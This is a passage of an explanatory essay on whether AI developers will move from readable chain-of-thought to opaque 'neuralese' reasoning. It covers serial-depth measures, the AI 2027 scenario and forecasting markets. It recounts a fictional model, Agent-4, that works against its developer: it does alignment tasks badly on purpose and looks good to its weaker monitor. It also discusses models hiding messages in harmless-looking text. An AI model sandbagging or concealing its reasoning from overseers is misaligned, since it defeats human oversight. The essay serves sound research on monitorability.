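# Will AI developers replace readable reasoning with opaque neural reasoning?

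## How models reason in text, and what could replace it

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small piece at a time. Since late 2024, the leading models have tackled hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, sometimes many pages of them, before answering. This text is called the model's *chain of thought*. People and automated monitors can read it, which gives developers some view of how a model arrived at an answer and, occasionally, of what it was trying to do.

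Mathematically, a model doesn't have to reason in words. It computes with lists of numbers, and researchers have built experimental models that pass those numbers directly from one reasoning step to the next. Long chains of reasoning that pass through no readable text are nicknamed *neuralese*. In several forecasts, most prominently the AI 2027 scenario of April 2025, leading developers adopt it. Whether they will depends on what a model loses by putting its intermediate results into words, what drawbacks the alternatives have, and how much developers value being able to read the reasoning when their competitors face the same choice. Judging these factors requires knowing how a model gets from one word to the next and why writing things down helps it.

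### Inside one forward pass

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*, and it holds whatever the model has worked out so far at that position in the text. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. A single run through the model is a *forward pass*, which produces one token in current models. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each vector, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026).

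A layer has two parts, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time, and attention, which brings in information from earlier in the text. Each earlier position has two vectors, a key and a value. Attention compares a "query" vector from the current position with each key, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it adds in. The software caches the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes this cache as a requirement for serving models at high throughput and a significant part of the cost of serving them.

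A model halfway through a long answer can draw on both the text and thousands of cached vectors from earlier positions, which no human reads. This may make it seem that the model already reasons in neuralese through its cache, and that the text contributes nothing to its reasoning.

That conclusion is wrong because information can move up through the layers or forward along the text, but never down to a lower layer. Layer 40 attends to the input that layer 40 received at each earlier position, which is the output of layers 1 to 39. Nothing layer 40 computes can reach layer 10 of a later position through the cache. A chain of steps in which each step needs the previous result can therefore pass through the layers only once, however long the text is and however many vectors are stored in memory.

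The limit applies only to consecutive steps. Each layer does a great deal of arithmetic in parallel, and some tasks that look sequential can be done in parallel too. For example, one can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut, such as a long plan in which each move depends on the result of the last. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty, as one such problem.

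### What writing things down adds

The chain of thought gets around the limit. After each forward pass, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the next pass takes that token in at the first layer. This makes a result from layer 100 available to layer 1. To multiply two seven-digit numbers in a single pass, for example, the model has to get every partial product and every carry right in that pass. If it writes out its working, each partial product becomes text that the next pass can start from.

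Rauno Arike, an AI safety researcher who has collected the arguments for and against a move to neuralese, roughly estimates how many serial operations a model can perform. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 94 layers. Arike counts three serial operations for attention and two for the MLP in each layer, which makes 470 in a forward pass. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens raises the total to as many as 4.7 million, but the model can perform no more than 470 between one token and the next.

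At the end of each pass, the model reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to one token from a vocabulary. Some researchers want to get rid of text because of this *text bottleneck*. Others want to keep it because any information that passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom must do so as tokens an observer can see, although the observer may not understand what the model uses them for.

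### Four changes that often get confused

News reports and online arguments tend to use the phrase "the model no longer thinks in English" for several different things, which vary greatly in how much hidden reasoning they allow.

A model's chain of thought could become **garbled text** without any change to the model's architecture. During reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving the task, which pushes its chain of thought to be useful whether or not people can follow it. The model might mix languages, drop grammar or give ordinary words new meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that, in current models, this pressure is still much weaker than the influence of pre-training on human writing, but they warn that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change that. Garbling makes the chain of thought harder to read, but the model still has to use tokens to carry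 out any long computation.

**Looped layers.** A developer can send the vector through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. This is called *recurrent depth*, and a model that uses it is a *looped transformer*. The model still produces a token at every position, but does more computation between tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay prompted by press reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, repeats a sensible point that a 32-layer model that runs its stack twice is no harder to monitor in principle than a 64-layer model that runs it once. However, with some looped designs a developer could train mostly with a low number of loops and raise it afterwards by changing a setting, whereas nobody can add 64 layers to a finished model that way.

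In a looped model, a developer can save memory by letting later loops overwrite the keys and values that earlier loops cached. An early loop at the next position then uses a late loop's results from the current one, so information runs back down the stack and the chain of hidden computation gets longer with every token. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) class this variant as far deeper than ordinary looping. A low loop count is therefore reassuring only if the cache stores each loop's keys and values separately.

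**Vectors in place of text.** Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, feeds the model's final vector back into the first layer as though it were the next token, without turning it into a word. This removes the limit on how many consecutive steps the model can take without producing text. If it takes 1,000 such steps, the hidden chain is 1,000 passes through the layers long. This is what forecasters mean by neuralese in the full sense.

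Several designs are close to opaque neural reasoning. In one, the model reasons in discrete tokens from a new vocabulary with no set relation to any human language. Another feeds back a weighted blend of many tokens at once. In the "full-bandwidth transformer", a stream of vectors runs alongside ordinary text. A reader would see a normal-looking chain of thought, while the vectors carried as much of the reasoning as the model had learned to put there. Readable English is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model is using that English to reason.

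**Opaque memories.** Many AI agents already keep notes between tasks, and anyone can read those notes if they are text. A developer could instead let the model save its internal vectors and load them later. The model could repeatedly load a vector, work on it further and save it again, so a single stored item might contain any amount of unread reasoning. Redwood Research lists similar designs, in which a group of agents stores shared memories as vectors or agents receive parts of each other's key-value caches. Methods that update the model's own weights while it works on a problem may also count as opaque memory, since the weights then act as a store that nobody can read, though Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that this classification is debatable.

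### How long a hidden chain has to be

Every transformer does some hidden reasoning, so a definition of neuralese needs a threshold for how much qualifies. Two people have proposed numerical thresholds.

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger wrote a test for a prediction market on whether early transformative AI systems will mainly use text. In the version quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a system passes if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations it uses to produce an answer goes through a format made up mostly of words or pieces of words. At least some human readers must be able to understand the text, but it does not have to be a faithful account of the reasoning. Roger estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 400 serial operations, so a model of that size could loop 250 times per token and still meet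 the test.

Arike thinks Roger's line of 100,000 operations without text is too lenient, because that would already be a large departure from how models work now. He sets the line at 10,000. By his count, Qwen3-235B would cross his line after 22 consecutive climbs without text and Roger's after 213.

Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objects to the whole approach. He has been asking specialists in circuit complexity what one can conclude from a limit on depth, and so far they agree that a limit provides significant assurance only if it is very low. He calls a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay on Astra takes him to mean hundreds of layers, not hundreds of operations, since ordinary models already exceed hundreds of operations.

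Irving has a point about where the numbers come from. Both thresholds separate today's models reasonably well from something plainly different, but neither is based on a measurement of how much a model could plan in secret within a given number of steps. The same essay's author guesses that a model with twice GPT-4's depth probably couldn't work out a robust scheme for faking the records of its own actions, but that one with ten or twenty times the depth might. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but if it is close to Qwen's, ten to twenty times comes to between 4,700 and 9,400 operations, which is under both thresholds. Although this is only a guess, it suggests treating 10,000 operations as the point where a model certainly counts as neuralese, while still worrying about models below it.

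### Opaque serial depth

A count of serial operations also depends on whether a normalisation step is included and whether attention is treated as one operation or three. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind wanted a measure that did not depend on such choices, so they took one from complexity theory.

Picture the model's computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes one or two numbers and produces one. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Since many different circuits compute the same function, they take the shallowest:

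depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C of permitted size that compute f, of the longest path in C

The size restriction (polynomial in the number of the model's parameters) is needed because a shallow circuit of unlimited size could compute any function by using a table of every possible input and its answer.

A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 9. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple nonlinear function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3. The rule for sums is the one that matters for large models. Adding n numbers adds log₂ n, rounded up, to the depth, because the numbers can always be added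 in pairs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn depth into *opaque serial depth* by marking certain points in the circuit as interpretable, normally the tokens, and measuring the longest stretch of computation between marked points. For an ordinary transformer, that stretch is a single forward pass. Their hand calculations, at the longest text each model accepts, give 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined (1B) and 11,662 for the largest (27B). These are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit is intractable. Their automatic calculator takes seconds, while the hand method takes hours, but it gives bounds about 28% higher.

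They also calculate that for a transformer with L layers, vectors of size D and a text of T tokens, depth grows as L × (log T + log D). Logarithms grow very slowly, so only the number of layers matters much. If the model reasons in vectors between question and answer, depth is multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. With an opaque memory, depth has no bound in terms of L, D and T.

Anyone using the definition has to make a major decision about which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at a given point. The other is to look at the training. If the model was trained to make that content imitate human writing or look good to human judges, and no other training pressure on it was very strong, people can probably read it.

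### Redwood's version, with numbers

Sheffield and colleagues turn the training-based test into one a developer could apply before training begins. Text counts as a readable break in the chain if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand (code and images qualify), if the model has acquired no new kinds of output beyond that material, and if nobody has since modified the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other sort of data. As a precaution, they also require that training not send gradients back through the tokens, because that would tune the tokens like any other internal vector. Coconut and the invented vocabulary both fail this test.

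The two groups disagree about the weighted blend of tokens. The Google DeepMind group would still call it interpretable, because its ingredients are ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Under Redwood's rules it is opaque, because such blends did not appear in pre-training and have no clear counterpart in language. For a blended chain of 1,000 steps, the two groups' answers differ by a factor of 1,000.

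The two groups also use different gates. A Redwood gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can combine several small operations, which lowers the calculated depth. Redwood calculates a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, while Google DeepMind calculates 4,490. Comparing published depths therefore requires checking which type of gate each one uses.

For a standard transformer Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

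depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the length of the vector, and the half-brackets mean "round up". Each logarithm stands for a sum the layer carries out. Three sums run over the full vector, one on the way into attention, one on the way out of it, and one on the way into the MLP. A fourth, on the way out of the MLP, runs over a vector that is usually four times as long, which adds 2 to its logarithm. The sequence-length term comes from attention's weighted sum over everything earlier in the text. The 17 is the sum of that extra 2, 7 for comparing queries with keys (typically 128 numbers long), and 8 for various small steps. As a check, Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, about 1% above the detailed figure.

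A larger model might have 100 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, and process a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the hidden size and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 2 × 17 = 86, and the forward pass has a depth of 8,600. Doubling the hidden size would add 400 to that, and doubling the length of the text would add 200. Running all the layers twice before each token doubles the depth to 17,200. If the model takes 1,000 steps in which it passes vectors to itself, the depth is 8.6 million.

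The table lists these results beside Arike's simpler count of five operations per layer, so that readers can compare both with the thresholds of 10,000 and 100,000.

| Design (100 layers) | Depth by Redwood's formula | Serial operations at five per layer | Over 10,000? | Over 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 8,600 | 500 | No | No |
| Same model, garbled text | 8,600 | 500 | No | No on length, but Roger's test also requires text that some readers can follow |
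| Whole stack run twice | 17,200 | 1,000 | No | No |
| 1,000 vector-to-vector steps | 8,600,000 | 500,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Opaque memory | Grows with each read and write | Grows likewise | Eventually | Eventually |

The twice-looped model's 17,200 does not make it neuralese by Arike's threshold of 10,000, because the two figures are in units that differ by a factor of about 17. In Redwood's units, Arike's threshold for this model is about 172,000, which would take 20 runs through the stack to reach, and Roger's is about 1.7 million.

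Doubling a model's depth is still a large increase by historical standards. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token). They estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth in ordinary transformers will double every three to four years. Looping a stack twice therefore adds as much depth as several years of ordinary growth. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised to find a closed one above twice that. Replacing text with vectors raises depth so far beyond these figures that disagreements about gates or rounding could not obscure the difference.

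### What the depth figure leaves out

The most obvious gap in the depth measure is that it ignores whether the text is readable. A model whose chain of thought had become private shorthand would score the same 8,600 as one that wrote clear English. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because nobody can know before training how readable a chain of thought will be. They also fear that if legibility counted towards the score, developers would train their models to write clean-looking English, which might be a less faithful guide to the reasoning. Their choice seems sound, but it means that a low depth figure is evidence only that the model has to put long reasoning through tokens. Readability has to be measured separately. One way to try is to reword the chain of thought and check whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops a lot, the model may have been relying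 on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, though the unfamiliar phrasing alone can also cause a drop.

Measures of depth can also miss opaque reasoning in text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and revise it over many rounds. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, both groups give such a model a low depth. Yet, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a draft with "The answer is 8" followed by one with "The answer is 7" shows that the model changed its best guess but not why.

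The figure can also come out too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has an unusually large depth because each of its 61 layers includes two long, repetitive normalisation routines. Together, these add 12,200 to the figure. Each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a secret plan, and Redwood's researchers accept this as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, gets its extra depth from a different form of attention, which they consider somewhat worrying for monitoring, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

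The length of the longest chain of hidden computation can fail to show how much happens across a group of agents. Suppose a developer already runs models that reason in vectors, and then lets a thousand of them exchange vectors instead of text. The longest chain might barely change, while the total amount of hidden computation grows a thousandfold. For this case, Sheffield and colleagues propose also measuring the total computation within any set of models that communicate without text.

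Depth also measures only how many consecutive steps a model has room for. A model with room for 17,200 steps may use them poorly, particularly if the second half comes from running the same weights again. A more direct test is to forbid the model a chain of thought and see which problems it can still solve. This is closer to what people are worried about, but the results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out, and the test can't be run until the developer has built the model.

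## What forecasters predicted

The most prominent forecast of neuralese is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI systems become better than people at AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors invented a leading company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals, including a Chinese company called DeepCent, are months behind.

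### Neuralese in the AI 2027 story

In the AI 2027 scenario, by March 2027 OpenBrain has thousands of copies of a model called Agent-2 working as automated researchers. They help it make two breakthroughs, one of which is "neuralese recurrence and memory". The next model, Agent-3, still has a text chain of thought, but it can also feed vectors from its residual stream back into its early layers and keep reasoning without writing anything down. AI 2027 compares an ordinary model to a person with short-term memory loss, who can make progress on a maths problem only by constantly taking notes. Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of vectors. Some of its memory banks last for a single task, and others are shared by all the agents working for one person, company or type of job. Because Agent-3 combines a vector chain with an opaque memory, its opaque serial depth has no fixed limit.

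The other breakthrough is a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model use far more computation on a problem than usual, trains a new model to reach the same results quickly, and repeats the process. With both breakthroughs, Agent-3 can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which the authors equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because coding is not the only limit on research. Agent-3 gets both breakthroughs at once, so the story does not estimate how much neuralese would add on its own.

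This makes OpenBrain's models harder to oversee. Its researchers used to get a good idea of what a model was thinking by reading its chain of thought. Now they have to ask Agent-3 to summarise its own thoughts, or study its vectors with interpretability tools, which are still crude methods for working out what a network's internal numbers represent. In September 2027 the company builds Agent-4, which Agent-3 is in charge of monitoring. Agent-4's neuralese is as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people.

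In AI 2027, Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, and the company finds evidence of this but no proof. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though they had been using some of their ability to do the work badly. Probes trained to detect thoughts about deception repeatedly signal it, but they are known to give false alarms. With DeepCent two months behind, executives can call all this circumstantial. The safety team never has a passage of text in which Agent-4 states its plan. AI 2027 attributes the problem partly to neuralese and partly to Agent-4 being much more capable than its monitor and knowing how to look good to it.

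*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow development. OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank, so half a million copies of Agent-4 have to send each other English messages on Slack, which weaker models can read in full. After the safety team catches the copies contradicting each other, the company shuts Agent-4 down. It puts most of its alignment effort into a new model, Safer-1, which has to "think in English" as the models of 2025 did. The developers avoid training its thoughts to look nice.

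Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It still has the wrong goals, because its training is much the same as Agent-4's, but it cannot plot for long without someone noticing. Readable reasoning also makes it harder for an executive to secretly make the model loyal to himself. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead to DeepCent. OpenBrain recovers largely because the American government forces the other leading American companies to sell it most of their computing power.

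Even in this ending, the company relies on English reasoning for only a few months, long enough to build an AI it trusts to read the next one's reasoning. Safer-2, which is both readable and well aligned, arrives in January 2028 and starts work on Safer-3. Safer-3 goes back to an architecture like Agent-4's, and Safer-2 can follow its reasoning but people can't. By April the company has a superintelligent Safer-4, and AIs have written most of the argument that it is safe. The 20-fold and 70-fold figures show how large a sacrifice the authors had in mind, but they are guesses and can't be used to estimate what a real company would lose by keeping text.

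### Why it hadn't happened by 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that had put neuralese into its best models by April 2025. They guessed that the gain in performance was small compared with the loss of training efficiency, since a company can train an ordinary model on all the tokens of a known sentence at once but would have to train a neuralese model on them one at a time. A company could avoid much of this inefficiency by adding neuralese only in post-training. They guessed that this had not been worthwhile either, partly because post-training was such a small part of training.

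The forecasters expected the balance to look much better by April 2027 because researchers would have found better techniques and post-training would take up a larger share of training. The shift toward post-training was under way within months. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a post from October 2025, points out that when xAI announced Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had scaled reinforcement learning up to the level of pre-training. Better techniques are harder to forecast from a trend, and the forecasters did not name a particular one.

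They named two alternatives that would have much the same effect in their story if neuralese didn't arrive. Developers might train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to interpret. Or it might become standard practice to train English chains of thought to look nice, until the models became good at passing each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor. They also said the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. In that case, they wrote, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

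The prediction about neuralese in *AI 2027* can be clearly tested, but the paper's larger worry about oversight could largely come true even if that prediction is wrong. This would happen if models in 2027 wrote in a private shorthand that no one could read. Shorthand is not fully equivalent to neuralese, though, because it still consists of tokens, which an observer can record, reword or delete to see what happens.

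AI 2027 places AGI in 2027 because its authors considered that the most likely single year at the time, though their medians were somewhat later. They regarded everything after 2026 as much less grounded than the earlier part. In July 2025 they added a note that updates to their forecast had pushed the median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. Another note gives Eli Lifland's median at publication as 2030, after he had allowed for factors outside their model.

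Those revisions are about automated coding, and they affect neuralese only because automated researchers help to invent it in the scenario. Human researchers could also find better techniques, and the growth of post-training doesn't depend on automation. Someone who thinks the scenario's timeline is several years too fast could still reasonably expect neuralese in 2027.

### Individual forecasts

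The October 2025 post argues that models reasoning in text are unlikely to become superhuman coders, and that developers will need either neuralese or some other architecture that gets more out of each forward pass. The argument uses *time horizons*, the research organisation METR's measure of AI ability. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The author reasons that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 800 hours, and that reinforcement learning can multiply a pre-trained model's horizon by at most 20, so the pre-trained model would need a horizon of 40 hours. Extrapolating from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, the author's central estimate is that training such a model would take 6.6 × 10²⁹ operations and around 5,000 trillion tokens of text, which is more text than exists.

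The calculation can't support that conclusion. The author's 95% interval for the training requirement runs from 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10³² operations, a more than 100,000-fold range, and its lower end is just below the 2 × 10²⁷ that the author considers feasible. The post also relied on an apparent slowdown in mid-2025, when METR's best result was 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is still far below 800 hours, but it makes it hard to argue that progress was already running out in 2025.

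By contrast, Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer who thought *AI 2027* was "way off", predicts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) that language models will still use a text chain of thought at the end of 2027. He expects them to plateau because he thinks they are good at recall and step-by-step processing but bad at the unconscious search for connections that produces new ideas.

Lunt doesn't think text is a good medium for reasoning. He compares a language model to someone who has to stop every ten seconds, write down one word and then lose all memory of the problem. The comparison overstates the handicap, since the model keeps its cache from one word to the next. He agrees with Kokotajlo and colleagues that neuralese would help, but thinks it would still lose information unless the memory were about as large as the model's entire intermediate state. A real solution would need a new architecture,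 which he expects to take a long time because recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run.

Lunt and the *AI 2027* team agree about what is wrong with text and what has kept companies from replacing it, but they disagree about how soon that obstacle will shrink. Lunt admits that he is guessing. The plateau he expects could count against his forecast, because developers who had stopped making progress with ordinary models would have more reason to try something else. He also isn't sure that a model with a persistent internal state should be called a language model, so if one appeared in 2027, he could still say that language models reason in text.

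Arike collected six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against, but finished not much closer to a confident opinion. He called himself slightly more optimistic about keeping current architectures than two prediction markets implied. Roger's market on whether early transformative AI will primarily use text stood at 47%. AI researcher Leo Gao's market on whether transformers would still be the best language models by 2026 stood at 91%.

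### The numbers from forecasting sites

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, opened the question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released to the public?* in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out. On 11 August, the median of its 13 forecasters' combined prediction was 19 June 2027. The middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to September 2028, and about 10% fell after the start of 2030.

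The Metaculus median is less precise than its exact date makes it look. Even if the 13 forecasters had been a random sample of well-informed people, which they weren't, the roughly 91% confidence interval for the median of all such people would run from the fourth-earliest to the fourth-latest of the 13 answers. The forecasters also chose to answer a question whose key phrase comes from *AI 2027*. In that story, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public in July 2027, within weeks of the Metaculus median. The forecasters may have reached their date independently, but the match is weak evidence for either forecast.

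The August median was not a stable estimate, and it moved later as more people joined. By 12 October 2025 there were 46 forecasters and the median was 26 September 2027, according to a list of related questions on the page for *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025). A commenter on Arike's article quoted a median of 11 October 2027. On 15 November, Metaculus had 49 forecasters and a median of 1 December 2027. The median had moved five and a half months later in about three months. The newcomers may have been more sceptical than the original 13, or some people may have changed their minds.

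The other numbers come from Manifold, where people bet play money called mana and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Roger's market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, was at 56% in May 2025, with nine traders. By December it was at 47%, with ten traders and 208 mana bet in total, less than the 1,000 mana Manifold gives each new user. The fall from 56% to 47% took about 25 mana of trading, so one person could have caused it.

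Julian Schulz, a researcher at Meridian in Cambridge, set up a market for a paper on how developers could use the chain of thought to argue that a model is safe. In that paper, Schulz (2025) treats neuralese and encoded reasoning as separate threats to monitoring. His market, *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, covers "state-of-the-art" models, meaning roughly the three to five best. In mid-December 2025, its seven traders had arrived at these probabilities:

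| By | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 5% |
| 1 July 2026 | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 38% |
| 1 July 2027 | 50% |
| 1 January 2028 | 54% |
| 1 July 2028 | 57% |
| 1 January 2029 | 66% |
| 1 July 2029 | 76% |
| 1 January 2030 | 87% |

The probability rises by 28 points in the year to July 2027, by 7 in the following year, and by 30 in the 18 months after that. There is no obvious reason why developers would be so much less likely to adopt neuralese between mid-2027 and mid-2028 than just before or after. More likely, a few people bet on particular dates and nobody smoothed out the result.

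The prediction market *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, which runs until the end of 2030, had 22 traders and a price of 70% at the start of February 2026. Its creator took the prediction from an essay by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. One trader who bet against it argued in the comments that models seem to form similar internal features whatever language they are working in. The trader suggested that, if so, good interpretability tools should be able to decipher neuralese, and thinking in it might not bring much benefit.

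All of these readings date from before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so none reflects the reports about the model's recurrent depth.

### What would count as neuralese

The people who wrote these questions meant different things by "neuralese" or "text", so similar forecasts don't necessarily show a consensus. For example, Metaculus in August 2025 and Schulz's market in December 2025 both had a median date around the middle of 2027.

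Under Schulz's definition, a model counts if some internal activation can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without being turned into something discrete, such as a token. It doesn't matter whether the model also writes readable text. A model whose recurrent connections all go through tokens doesn't count, even if nobody can understand the tokens.

The creator of the market on Alexander's prediction was more interested in whether people can follow the model's thinking. The market resolves yes if they can't and millions of people use the model. A model that thinks in a mixture of text, images and video would probably count as one they can't follow. If Alexander writes about this, the creator will probably defer to him.

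In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?*, Roger's conditions combine a weak test of readability with an architectural limit of 100,000 serial operations without text. For scale, he notes that a human brain could perform that many serial operations in 1 minute 40 seconds if each neuron took a millisecond to respond.

The table applies the three definitions to some possible leading models. "Yes" means the model would count as neuralese or, under Roger's definition, as not primarily using text.

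| How the model reasons | Roger's market | Schulz's market | Market for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of vectors, no text | Yes, beyond 100,000 operations | Yes | Yes, if people can't follow it |
| Readable text with vectors fed back alongside | Yes, beyond 100,000 operations | Yes | Unclear |
| Text that no person can understand | Yes | No | Probably |
| Pleasant English that hides messages | No | No | Unclear |
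| Readable text, layers looped a few times per token | No | Perhaps, if the design sets no limit on loops | Probably not |

The third and fourth rows are the two substitutes in *AI 2027*. Both would be a serious loss for anyone trying to monitor a model, but neither is neuralese under Schulz's definition. Conversely, Schulz's market would resolve to yes if a company added a small vector connection, as in the second row, to a model that still did nearly all its reasoning in plain English.

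Roger's 47% also doesn't imply a 53% chance of neuralese. To count as primarily using text, a system must generate its answer with at least a million serial operations, which is about 2,500 tokens for a model the size of GPT-3. A system that thought in clear English but used fewer operations wouldn't count. The question concerns the first publicly announced AI that lets AI companies do in 10 days what would have taken them 300 days with the AI of 2020, whenever it arrives. Someone who expects neuralese in 2035 could still bet on text if they thought such an AI would come first. Roger will judge the outcome himself, relying on speculation about the architecture if necessary, and the market stays open until 2100.

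The forecasts also differ on whether a company has to release the model. The Metaculus question is about a public release. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 for months before it offers a smaller version to the public, and oversight begins to fail during those months. Schulz's market would count a model that a company used internally for real work, if outsiders found out about it.

Gao's market is the least informative about neuralese, although Arike mentioned it alongside Roger's. In *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, Gao was looking for a change as large as the one from recurrent neural networks, the older design that processed text one step at a time, to transformers. A modified transformer still counts as a transformer. A model that fed its vectors back to its first layer, as Coconut does, would probably count too, so the 91% was compatible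 with neuralese arriving at any time. Traders were also unsure what counted, and asked Gao whether Mamba, a rival architecture, was a transformer.

A similar Manifold market, *Is attention all you need?*, follows a bet between the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush about whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. It had 129 traders, far more than any of the markets on neuralese, and stood at 64% in April 2026. One trader gave up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. That shift would leave fewer people trying to make neuralese work, but it would also raise the share of post-training, one of the two changes that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected to make neuralese worth adopting.

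## How much is lost when a thought becomes a word

The main technical argument for neuralese, which *AI 2027* also uses, is that text can carry only a small part of a model's thoughts. A choice among 100,000 equally likely tokens carries log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The residual stream behind that choice might consist of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits, which is about 7,900 times as much. But only the token goes back to the first layer.

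The ratio gives developers a reason to replace text only if four further claims are true:

1. The vector holds far more *useful* information than the token.
2. Later forward passes have no other way to get that information.
3. Passing on the whole vector wouldn't cause worse problems, such as a build-up of errors.
4. A model that learned to reason from text could use what it received.

### Capacity and useful information

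The vector takes up 131,072 bits of memory, but that is only an upper limit on the information it contains. The last digits of each number may be mostly rounding noise, and many of the numbers may encode the same facts. The 16.6 bits are also an upper limit, because some tokens are far more likely than others in real text.

When a model picks a token, it loses computed results that later passes have to recompute or do without. Strictly speaking, it loses no information, because anyone with the model's weights and the text so far can recalculate the vector. Bits are a poor measure of the loss because the result of a long calculation may be a single digit, and a vector of 131,072 bits may contain nothing the next step needs.

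Text also limits how fast a model can pass on results more than it limits what they can contain. Ten tokens can form 10⁵⁰ different sequences. When a conclusion is too subtle for one word, the model can write a sentence, though each token takes a forward pass. Copying out the entire vector would take 7,900 tokens, but stating that a chess move loses a knight takes only a handful.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured one part of what a model discards, the probabilities of the tokens it didn't choose. The model was QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On maths problems, its uncertainty about the next token averaged 0.18 nats (0.26 bits), about the same as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4%. When uncertainty was higher, the likely alternatives were often just different prepositions or punctuation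 marks, so the discarded probabilities seem to have contained little worth keeping. The measurement doesn't cover the rest of the vector, which might hold plans for later sentences that have no effect on the next word.

Language may capture most of the distinctions that matter. People have coined words for the differences they found worth noting, and models learn many of their concepts from text that uses those words. But people developed words mainly to talk to each other, so words are unlikely to also be the best medium for a task like tracking forty interacting variables in a program.

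### Do people think in words?

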